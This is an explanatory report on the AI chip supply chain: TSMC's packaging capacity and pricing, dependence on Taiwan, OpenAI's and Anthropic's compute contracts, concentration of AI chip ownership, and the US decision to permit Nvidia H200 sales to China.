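TSMC says little about its packaging capacity, though it says a good deal about demand. The best-known estimates come from TrendForce, a market research firm. Tom's Hardware reports them as more than 106,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. Taiwan's *China Times* expects over 130,000 in 2026 and 200,000 in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs*. The bank Mizuho has raised its 2026 estimate from 120,000 to 140,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能*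 (2026). Some of these figures may be yearly averages and others December levels, which differ widely when capacity is growing so fast.

| | TSMC's own statements | Outside estimates and reports |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging capacity | So tight that it limits customers' growth | 106,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026; 200,000 to 227,000 in 2027 |
| Packaging prices | No confirmation of an increase | 10 to 20 percent higher |
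| Advanced wafer prices | No sudden jump of four or five times | 5 to 10 percent higher in 2027, and up to 25 percent for some orders |
| Supply of tools | No bottleneck foreseen in July; supply tight in October | Up to nine months' wait for packaging tools |
| Investment | $60 to 64 billion in 2026 | $75 to 90 billion in 2027 |
| Duration | Very strong demand until about 2029 or 2030 | Too little capacity for at least two more years |

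Memory buyers face a similar wait. SK Hynix has predicted lead times stretching into 2028, and Epoch AI expects the memory bottleneck to last through 2027. Memory makers have also used the shortage to charge much more than TSMC has. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was about 68 percent, and Wei said he was jealous of one memory company's 86 percent.

The reported price increases are small compared with what AI companies spend. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $8.3 billion on CoWoS in 2025, so a 20 percent rise would have added about $1.7 billion, or 3 percent of their total component costs. An increase of that size is unlikely to discourage many buyers.

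The number of chips that TSMC can package follows from a simple formula in Epoch AI's method:

chips = wafers × packages per wafer × share that work

Epoch AI estimates packages per wafer from each chip's dimensions. A forecast by the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES gives a rough average. According to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*, DIGITIMES expects companies to ship 26 million high-end AI chips in 2027, of which TSMC will package 85.8 percent, or 22.3 million. It expects TSMC's customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers that year, which works out at about 10 working chips per wafer. The true average for AI chips may be somewhat higher, because some of those wafers are for ordinary server processors.

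At that ratio, TrendForce's 106,000 wafers a month would yield about 13 million AI chips in 2026. A full year at 227,000 wafers a month would yield about 28 million. If capacity rises steadily through 2027 and reaches the 227,000 target only in December, the year's total would be nearer 21 million, close to DIGITIMES's forecast.

If every chip sold in 2026 were as powerful as Nvidia's GB200, which equals 2.5 H100s, 13 million chips would supply the equivalent of about 33 million H100s. Recent sales growth implies the same total. The match is partly luck, because many of the chips are less powerful than a GB200, but it suggests that there is enough packaging capacity for sales to keep growing at about their recent rate. A six-month training run of the size Epoch AI forecast for 2030 would need about half of 2026's output.

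### Who gets the chips

TSMC hasn't raised its prices enough to reduce demand to what it can make, so it has to choose which orders to fill. It plans capacity several years ahead with its customers, and with the cloud companies that buy from them. Long-standing customers have an advantage because designers have to adapt a chip to a particular foundry's process. Wei says that choosing a foundry, testing a design and reaching mass production takes about five years.

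Buyers can also reserve capacity through long contracts. In *Broadcom sounds the alarm*, Jacobs reports that a director at Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs, said he would once have called TSMC's capacity effectively infinite. Many companies in the chip supply chain now sign agreements for three or four years, and Samsung is seeking contracts of three to five. Customers have reportedly also offered to fund SK Hynix's new production lines and the lithography machines to equip them. Buyers who want more than their TSMC allotment may have to pay a premium.

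These arrangements favour companies that can forecast their needs and commit billions of dollars early. Nvidia used about 59 percent of CoWoS capacity and 69 percent of HBM in 2025, and it held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Even so, TSMC turned down requests for additional chips from both Nvidia and Broadcom, according to a report by The Information that Maruccia summarises in *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*. Broadcom wanted the chips for Google's data centres, so a Taiwanese foundry was in effect limiting how much compute an American AI developer could have.

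Customers who can't get enough CoWoS have begun to turn to other companies for packaging, though logic dies are much harder to get outside TSMC. DIGITIMES expects the packaging companies ASE and Amkor to handle 466,000 wafers with similar techniques in 2027, five and a half times as many as in 2026, mostly for server processors. It also expects Amazon to use Intel's packaging for some of its Trainium 3 chips from the first half of 2027, and Google to do the same for a TPU in 2028. Wei says he welcomes this, since customers with more packaging can buy more of TSMC's wafers.

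### Why TSMC doesn't simply build for all the demand

The cost of a new plant explains much of TSMC's caution. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* estimates that a plant making 20,000 2-nanometre wafers a month costs $25 to 35 billion. At $20,000 a wafer, which is Epoch AI's price for the 3-nanometre process, the plant would bring in $4.8 billion a year. Sales would take five to seven years to match the cost of construction, before paying for staff or materials. A 2-nanometre wafer should sell for more, but a half-empty plant would still lose a great deal of money.

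TSMC also has reason to doubt its customers' forecasts. According to Maruccia, Wei said the most advanced lines can meet only a third of demand, but customers in a shortage may ask for more than they need in the hope of getting enough. Several may also be counting on winning the same business. In July Wei told analysts he believed each customer was telling him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore makes its own estimate and checks whether its customers' data centres are progressing. By October it was sending its own teams to inspect construction and power supplies at American sites, and Wei said the results were good.

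Demand could still fall. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* quotes Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, who says it would quickly hurt chipmakers if the biggest buyers slowed their spending, either because of funding costs or because AI developers chose to slow down. TSMC had shrinking margins and idle production lines after the pandemic boom in electronics, and doesn't want that to happen again.

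TSMC would be left with empty plants if it built too many, but much of the harm from building too few falls on others, because TSMC still sells everything it makes while AI developers wait. The main risk to TSMC from building too few is that a long shortage drives customers to Intel or Samsung, and this appears to be influencing its plans. It raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and Wei said in October that he had no intention of leaving business to competitors. But he kept the 2026 budget unchanged that month, even as TSMC raised its forecast for the year's sales growth to 44 percent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*.

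### What depends on Taiwan

Most of TSMC's new capacity will be in Taiwan, where most of its existing capacity is. The company has nearly 20 plants under way worldwide, 13 of them in Taiwan, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). China claims Taiwan as its territory, and the island lies in an earthquake zone.

A blockade would keep chips from leaving Taiwan and materials and fuel from arriving, so plants would stop when their stocks ran out. In a war, bombing could destroy the plants, or the engineers who run them could flee. Replacing either would take years, even if the chip designs survived. An earthquake would usually do less damage. It could spoil wafers in production and stop the tools until engineers realigned them, though a severe one could wreck cleanrooms. Losing either logic chip production or packaging in Taiwan would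 halt most AI chip production, including chips that use Korean memory. Chinese foundries would be the main exception, but they make far fewer and less advanced chips.

Data centres already in operation would keep running, but AI compute would stop growing. It has been growing so fast that a short interruption would matter. If sales had stopped for all of 2025, the total compute that companies had bought by the end of that year would have been about a third of what it actually was.

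The Gulf war of 2026 was a mild test of how delays in materials affect chipmaking. Disruption in the Strait of Hormuz affected supplies of chemicals that chipmakers need, and TSMC had been monitoring its helium supply since March, according to Financial Express. Chipmakers use helium, a by-product of natural gas, to cool wafers, and Qatar, one of the largest producers, normally exports it through the strait. The disruption doesn't seem to have reduced TSMC's output by the autumn. The company's revenue rose 16 percent between the second and third quarters, and it reported higher wafer shipments. This is reassuring about a partial disruption to a few materials, but it is weak evidence of what would happen in a blockade that cut off all of them.

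### What Arizona will and won't replace

The United States is trying to reduce this dependence, and President Trump has pressed Taiwan to move more chipmaking to America. TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, where it intends to build ten wafer plants, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*.

TSMC's first Arizona plant has been in volume production since late 2024, using a 4-nanometre process from the same family as the one for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The second, which will make 3-nanometre wafers, is due to start mass production in the third quarter of 2027, according to the Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). TSMC planned to begin moving tools into the third in September 2027, and in July 2026 it was preparing the site for the fourth (Chen,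 *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). Work on the fifth began on 4 December 2026, but it has no public production date (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026).

TSMC introduces its newest processes in Taiwan first. It has made 2-nanometre wafers there since late 2025, while its Arizona plants have yet to start making 3-nanometre ones. A plant that TSMC is considering in Texas wouldn't make 2-nanometre chips until 2031, about three years after the company expects volume production on the next process, A14. Taiwan has also debated limits on how advanced TSMC's foreign plants may be. The delay in bringing new processes to foreign plants matters less for AI chips, because their designers usually adopt a process after phone makers do. The second Arizona plant will be able to use the process that Nvidia's Rubin GPUs need about a year after Nvidia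 moved to it.

Limited supply is a bigger problem for TSMC than the cost of its foreign plants. Wei said in June 2026 that even with the additional Arizona plants, TSMC wouldn't be able to fill all its American customers' orders. TSMC expects its foreign plants to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next several years, which it can afford because its margin is about 66 percent.

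Packaging is harder to relocate than the number of new wafer plants suggests. A blockade of Taiwan would also stop any logic dies made in Phoenix that still have to go there for packaging. TSMC is working to relocate packaging too. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, has a five-year, $2 billion contract to make silicon interposers, the thin wiring layers inside a CoWoS package, in the United States. It expects to increase production in the first half of 2028. But another plant will still have to attach the dies and memory to the interposer and test the finished package.

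## How OpenAI obtains its computing power, and who owns the world's AI chips

TSMC decides how much of its capacity each chip designer gets. Most of the finished chips go to a handful of cloud companies, which use some and rent out the rest. OpenAI is one of their biggest customers. By Epoch AI's central estimate, it used more compute than any other developer at the end of 2025, but it owned very little of the hardware. Almost all of its 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity was in data centres belonging to suppliers such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

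Renting computing power spares OpenAI the cost of buying chips and constructing buildings. But it has to commit to large payments years ahead, because few suppliers would build on this scale without a customer. The total it has promised depends on which agreements one counts.

### What OpenAI has signed and what it has announced

OpenAI has signed computing contracts worth $730.4 billion, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) from AIStockWire, a small site that tracks such contracts. This matches the combined value of OpenAI's agreements with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave and Cerebras listed in *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), a German article for investors. The total excludes OpenAI's chip agreements with AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia, which the companies announced in gigawatts.

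| Supplier | Reported size | What OpenAI is to get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion over five years from 2027 | Up to 4.5 GW of data centres | Signed |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Azure cloud services | Signed |
| Amazon | $138 billion | Cloud services | Signed for $38 billion, then extended |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Cloud services | Three signed contracts |
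| Cerebras | More than $20 billion to 2028 | Computing capacity on Cerebras chips | Signed |
| AMD | 6 GW | GPUs, from late 2026 | Definitive agreement |
| Broadcom | 10 GW | Chips that OpenAI designs, from late 2026 | Term sheet in October 2025 |
| Nvidia | Up to 10 GW | GPUs, with financing from Nvidia | Preliminary in early 2026 |

Under the largest contract, Oracle must build the data centres, and OpenAI pays $300 billion over five years for the computing they provide. In November Oracle said it had arranged all the money it needed, according to Infobae's *Oracle asegura que tiene fondos para cumplir su contrato* (2026). It also said that its campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained its Astra model, was nearly complete, and that it had the permits for another gigawatt-scale site at Shackelford.

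Even the signed contracts may commit OpenAI to less spending than their totals suggest, because many of the amounts are maximums. OpenAI has made no public filing, and AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of its contract value, so outsiders can't tell what it would owe if it left early. Suppliers usually deliver capacity in stages, and OpenAI's costs build up as each stage opens, so if a data centre opens late, OpenAI also pays later.

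OpenAI's contract with Cerebras shows how entangled buyer and supplier can become. Cerebras sells an alternative to Nvidia's GPUs, and OpenAI's first order, in January 2026, was for $10 billion. The order has since doubled and is now worth nearly 40 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue. OpenAI has also lent Cerebras $1 billion and holds warrants, which are rights to buy its shares on terms fixed in advance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally invested in Cerebras in its early years (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

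AMD also offered shares to win OpenAI's business. Its warrant lets OpenAI acquire up to 160 million shares, roughly 10 percent of the company, in steps as it buys and installs AMD's chips, according to Quartz's *Tracking OpenAI's flurry of deals with Nvidia, Walmart, AMD, and more*. OpenAI therefore gains if AMD's share price rises, and that gain lowers the real cost of the chips.

The agreements with Broadcom and Nvidia were less firm when the companies announced them. 3DTested, a hardware site, describes the Broadcom deal as a term sheet, an outline of the main terms that normally comes before a full contract. The AI Track's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Compute Agreement With Cerebras Systems* (2026) reports that the Nvidia deal was still not final early in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* reached its widely repeated 2025 total by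 multiplying more than 20 gigawatts of agreements by about $50 billion per gigawatt. Up to half of that capacity was to come from Nvidia, so a large part of the trillion dollars was spending that OpenAI planned but was not obliged to make.

### OpenAI's spending plans to 2030

OpenAI's spending plans for compute have changed several times in a year. In February 2026 it gave investors a target of about $600 billion. By July it planned to spend $750 billion by 2030, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). But an investor presentation from the same month gave a figure of $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The two July figures may cover different years or different costs.

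Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, instead based his estimate on the known contracts. If everyone carries them out as planned, he estimates, OpenAI will spend up to $614 billion by 2030, and its annual spending will peak at $184 billion in 2031, according to IT之家's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. He expects delays and cancellations to reduce or postpone some of this spending.

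Those sums far exceed OpenAI's present income. It committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If Moerdler's total includes that year, OpenAI would have to spend an average of about $140 billion a year over the next four. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the company expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. That implies revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, less than it committed to spending on compute that year. OpenAI also expects to use up $40 billion more cash in 2027.

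Growth may already be slowing. OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, about 20 percent below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. It had been close to $50 billion two months earlier. OpenAI replied that revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising was growing fast. But it is now trying to raise $20 billion from investors, after first seeking at least $30 billion at a higher valuation. The July plans are therefore best read as what OpenAI would like to buy if it can earn and raise enough money.

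### How Google and Anthropic differ

Google can put its own chips in its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, including almost 4 million from its own TPUs. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, used about a third of the total. The rest ran search, advertising and other products or served cloud customers, including DeepMind's competitors. Google can move chips between these uses without negotiating with a landlord, though it loses revenue when it takes them from paying customers. It still depends on Broadcom and TSMC to produce the TPUs, and it now rents some capacity from SpaceXAI.

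Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also rents its computing power but uses more kinds of chip than OpenAI. It runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Its own software divides the work among them, which makes it easier to switch suppliers.

Anthropic's contracts are much better known because the company had to describe them before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) adds up the deals in the filing to about $800 billion. Other counts are lower, mainly because they leave out chip leases or capacity that Anthropic has reserved for later. The biggest deals are about $161 billion in rent to Broadcom for TPUs, up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, and at least $114.5 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon.

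Anthropic owes minimum payments to Google until 2033 and to Amazon until 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. It can leave early only if the supplier seriously breaks the contract and fails to put it right. But about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) points out that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Using several suppliers protects Anthropic if one fails to deliver, but not if demand for Claude falls.

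### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Google alone owned about 25 percent. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent. That leaves roughly 24 percent for everyone else, including SpaceXAI, specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave, universities and governments.

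Epoch AI reaches these figures by dividing its estimates of chip sales among buyers, using company accounts, analysts' reports and news of large purchases. It counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that rents them out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that some of the compute it assigns to one company may have several owners, because outside investors help to pay for many data centres. Cloud companies also rent from one another. The figures are good evidence that a few companies dominate, but they don't show exactly how much compute each one can use.

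The use of AI chips is also concentrated. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimates. That was about 30 percent of all the AI compute that companies had bought by then.

Nvidia supplied 65.5 percent of the computing power shipped by the five main AI chip designers in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google supplied about 22 percent, AMD and Amazon about 5 percent each, and China's Huawei 3 percent. Google and Amazon mostly install their chips in their own data centres, so these figures understate Nvidia's share of sales to outside buyers. Excluding those two companies, Nvidia's share was 89 percent.

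The cloud companies need enormous amounts of capital to stay ahead, and they justify much of it with orders they have yet to fill. Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google had about $2.5 trillion of unfilled orders in the autumn of 2026. *Oracle Aktie fällt unter 100 Dollar* (2026) cites a market commentator's estimate that about 31 percent of this total came from OpenAI and 13 percent from Anthropic. These shares are rough because the companies don't publish the split.

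### What an owner can ask for

When chips are scarce, their owner can choose whom to serve first and what to ask in return. Microsoft obtained a lot from OpenAI this way. By July 2025 it had committed $13 billion in funding and received several rights in exchange, according to Microsoft filings compiled by Hudson Labs. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in its own products, other companies' software could reach them only through Azure, and Microsoft had the first right to supply any new capacity OpenAI needed. The two companies have since replaced that agreement.

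Anthropic's suppliers also finance it. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on the company's revenue, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Broadcom is lending Anthropic up to $42 billion at 9 percent interest towards the rent on its chips, with the interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and has agreed to keep its stake at no more than 12 percent.

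The most direct power a compute owner has over a customer is to stop serving it. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, disclosed in a filing quoted by Willison (2026) that either side could end its agreement with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. At the time, Anthropic was due to pay $1.25 billion a month. The two companies have since expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and the notice clause takes effect when the initial periods end in early 2027. SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, so from then on a competitor will be able to withdraw a large part of Anthropic's compute within three months.

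Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledges that a company that is at once its investor, supplier and competitor may have reasons to act against its interests. In response, Anthropic leases the computing equipment itself and pays other firms only to provide and run the buildings, an approach called Anthropic Direct. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports that it began signing these leases around the end of September.

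### Whether a few companies have too much power

Critics of this concentration worry that a few executives who don't answer to the public can decide who gets to develop frontier AI. One reply is that suppliers compete. OpenAI once relied mainly on Microsoft but now also has large contracts with Oracle and Amazon. Microsoft sells compute to Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, so a developer that one cloud company turned away would have a good chance of finding another.

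But competition helps a developer most before it signs. Once Anthropic has promised Amazon payments until 2036, a better offer from another supplier is of limited use. Developers also have a narrow choice of suppliers, since Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon hold over half of the $1.57 trillion in contracts that AIStockWire counts.

The suppliers also depend on their customers. OpenAI accounts for around half of Oracle's unfilled orders, and Oracle has about $167 billion of debt, including leases. When news of OpenAI's weak revenue came out, Oracle's shares fell 9.4 percent in a day. Oracle could hardly afford to cut OpenAI off. This dependence makes cloud companies less likely to dictate terms to the leading developers, but smaller customers lack this leverage.

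Customers can also design their own chips. Google's TPUs have made it much less dependent on Nvidia, and OpenAI is trying to do the same by working with Broadcom. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also have chip programmes, but at the end of 2025 Nvidia still supplied most of the compute owned by the big American cloud companies other than Google. Custom chips also have to be made by a foundry, usually TSMC, so a company that avoids Nvidia's prices still competes with Nvidia for wafers and packaging.

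Governments have powers that no company can match, but they don't use them to make most decisions about who gets AI chips. An export licence covers whether chips may go to a foreign buyer, not whether Google gives its next 100,000 TPUs to DeepMind or to Anthropic. Governments would need other rules to control that, and they would first need to know what the companies have agreed.

Much of this is currently secret. Anthropic's terms became public because it wanted to sell shares, while OpenAI has postponed its own listing. Suppliers' accounts reveal only some of the missing information. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Adding It Up* that when a report about OpenAI's revenue pushed down the shares of seven suppliers on 8 October, none of them mentioned OpenAI in a filing that day or the next. The rules for disclosing an important customer are based on a single year or a single transaction,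 so a contract can shape a supplier's plans for the end of the decade well before the supplier has to name the customer.

Perhaps a dozen companies are deciding among themselves how most of the world's AI compute will be used, and they have to explain very little of it to anyone else. The evidence better supports this weaker version of the critics' claim. It doesn't support the strongest version, in which one company could shut a leading developer out of the market for long.

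### What is left for everyone else

Universities, small companies and most governments can rent chips from the same cloud companies, which also offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic and models whose weights anyone can download. These services are enough for most purposes, but renters with small budgets have little bargaining power. Anthropic says that compute bought at short notice usually costs more per unit, and a university can't offer a supplier ten years of guaranteed payments to get a better price.

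At the costs used earlier for large data centres, a cluster of 1,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips would cost about $84 million to build. Running for 100 days with eight-bit numbers at 40 percent of its peak speed, it could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 in 2023 and about a thirtieth of the computation used to train Grok 4. A national laboratory or a group of universities could afford such a cluster and do serious research with it, including safety research on models of that size, but couldn't use it to train a frontier model or repeat the largest experiments to check a developer's claims.

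Countries without large data centres can invite a foreign cloud company to build them, but the company decides which customers may use the chips unless the host country negotiates a share. Epoch AI's figures count these chips as the company's own.

Moerdler expects the specialised cloud companies to come under pressure once the shortage eases, because they have borrowed at high interest rates and need constant rental income. If OpenAI or Anthropic took less capacity than planned, those companies would have a strong reason to rent it to universities and smaller firms at lower prices. Some might also go bankrupt, and larger cloud companies could then buy their chips.

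## The US decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China

Cloud companies and chip designers largely decide among themselves who gets AI chips, but they need a US export licence to sell the more powerful ones to China. The United States introduced these controls in 2022 to limit China's progress in AI and its military use of AI. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, one of the restricted chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its licensing policy in January 2026. Nvidia stopped its shipments in November. By then, few of the approved chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres.

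The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which is two generations behind the company's newest chips. It calculates at the same speed as the H100, so one H200 counts as one H100-equivalent. However, it has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, compared with 80 in the H100.

### What an exporter has to show

Before January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell chips like the H200 to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews applications case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions. It judges each one on its merits and can still refuse. The policy covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500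 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's GB200 has a total processing performance of roughly 40,000, far above the limit.

Only exports from the United States qualify. Covington (2026), a law firm, notes that BIS still presumes denial for chips going to China from a third country and for chips that a Chinese company wants to install abroad. Alibaba therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

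Under the volume cap, the total processing performance a company exports to China for each model may be no more than 50 percent of what it has shipped to customers in the United States since the model's launch. For example, if Nvidia had shipped two million H200s to American customers, it could export one million. The limit stops rising once American customers move to newer chips.

The exporter must also certify that the sales won't reduce supply to American customers. The sales must not delay any US order for any of the company's advanced chips beyond normal lead times, or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

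Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory has to test a sample of the chips. It measures their speed, memory and connections to confirm that they are no more powerful than the licence allows. This prevents a company from exporting a better chip under an old name, but it can't show who uses the chip afterwards.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies mainly on the buyer for information about who will use the chips and how. The exporter has to confirm that the chips aren't for military use, describe how the buyer screens its own customers, and list any remote users from China and seven other countries. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's approval to share the weights of models trained on them with anyone the licence doesn't name. That would seem to rule out publishing the weights, which many Chinese developers do.

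The 25 percent tariff comes from a separate measure, although it is often listed with these conditions. Trump originally announced a 25 percent fee for the US government, according to JD Supra. The government then raised tariffs on imported chips that meet the same performance thresholds as those in the licensing policy, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Nvidia's chips incur the tariff because they come from Taiwan and must enter the United States for testing. Taxing the chips as imports avoids the US Constitution's ban on export taxes.

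### What the numbers count

Four figures appear in most accounts of the H200 policy, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| About 3.44 million | Chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to export to China | Data released in November 2026 |
| 879,868 | Chips that BIS had approved, marked as not shipped | 11 May 2026 |
| About 600,000 | H200s reportedly in Hong Kong, awaiting entry to mainland China | Reported by November 2026 |
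| $2.4 billion | Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |

The first two come from licensing data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published. BIS approved about a quarter of the chips requested. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Tencent received permission to buy all 150,000 chips it wanted, while Alibaba received permission for 75,000 of about 950,000. The data don't identify the chip models. If all 3.44 million chips requested had been H200s, the volume cap would have required American customers to have received nearly 7 million. That is about a third of all the AI compute that companies worldwide had bought by the end of 2025, so BIS could hardly have approved the full amount.

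A Commerce Department official told Congress in February that Nvidia hadn't sold a single H200 to China under the new policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said shipments had begun but there had been "very few", as Shepardson and Freifeld report.

The Hong Kong figure comes from Reuters, which Financial Express cites. It also reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Sales of $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would mean only $4,000 per chip, while an H200 normally costs tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia's sales to China in the previous quarter were even smaller. Either most of those chips weren't part of the reported sales, or the estimate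 is too high. Financial Express also notes that the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products, and Nvidia hasn't said how much came from the H200.

### Why Beijing kept out chips that Washington had approved

Even with a US licence, Nvidia can't sell the H200 in China unless the Chinese government lets the chip in. When reporters asked Huang in December 2025 whether Beijing would accept it, he said "We have no clue" (Taipei Times, 2025). In mid-January, on the day BIS posted the new policy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reported that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had said China was rejecting the chip. Nvidia confirmed in an August filing that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products, according to *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (The Korea Times, 2026).

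Beijing wants Chinese technology companies to use Chinese chips. Domestic chipmakers need large customers to pay for new factories and to find the faults in their hardware and software. Companies such as Alibaba and Tencent are the obvious candidates, but they would have less reason to use weaker domestic chips if they could buy as many H200s as they liked.

China also has reason to doubt that American supplies will last. The United States banned these sales in 2022 and allowed them again in 2025, and a future president or Congress could reverse the decision. A company that had built its data centres around Nvidia's chips and software would then have to replace both.

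Still, Beijing let a few companies have about 10,000 H200s each. This looks more like rationing than a complete ban. It would give the leading developers some good hardware while leaving most orders for domestic suppliers, but China's developers have less computing power in the meantime.

### The case for selling

Nvidia has a financial interest in the Chinese market, which Huang valued at $50 billion in 2025. Trump said the sales would also support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The proceeds were modest, as the $2.4 billion was about 2.2 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue for the quarter, and a 25 percent tariff on that amount would bring in $600 million. Not all of the $2.4 billion is extra income for Nvidia, because its AI chips are in short supply and it could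 use some of the same memory and packaging for chips that it sells elsewhere.

Huang argues that customers who use American chips come to depend on American technology. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared this to a drug dealer hooking customers to gain power over them. But the United States can use that power only by threatening to cut off supplies, and a buyer who expects the threat will try not to become dependent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar objection in January. He wrote that China was determined to build its own chip industry anyway, and that sales would give it a big boost during the years this would take. Beijing's restrictions support his claim about China's determination. They also meant that Huang's strategy wasn't fully tested, because Chinese companies couldn't buy enough H200s to become newly dependent on them.

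Huang also argues that a ban protects Chinese chipmakers from competition, and this argument seems to have influenced the White House. A letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) cites reports that officials believed a large Huawei system performed as well as Nvidia's best, and that Huawei could make a few million of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. If they were right, blocking H200 sales would deny China little and lose Nvidia customers.

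The licence applications suggest that Chinese chips weren't such a good substitute. Alibaba is unlikely to have wanted 950,000 H200-class chips if it could easily have bought equally good ones in China, although it may have asked for more than it needed. Independent analysts, including Epoch AI, generally put the best Chinese AI chips three to five years behind American ones, according to Voice of America's *Керівник Nvidia відповів на питання сенаторів США про свій роман*.

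Whether American sales take business from Huawei depends on how many chips Huawei can make. If it has chips it can't sell, each imported H200 may replace a domestic one. If it already sells everything it makes, imports add to China's total computing power and do little to reduce Huawei's revenue. Beijing evidently thought imports would hurt domestic chipmakers, at least in the long run, which is some evidence for Huang's view, but it could prevent that harm by refusing the chips.

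### The case against selling

The main objection is that sales would give a rival more computing power. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100-equivalents. If the 879,868 approved chips were all H200s, they would have nearly doubled that amount. Tencent's 150,000 chips alone could perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days if they ran eight-bit calculations at 40 percent of peak speed. That is twice the estimated amount used to train Grok 4.

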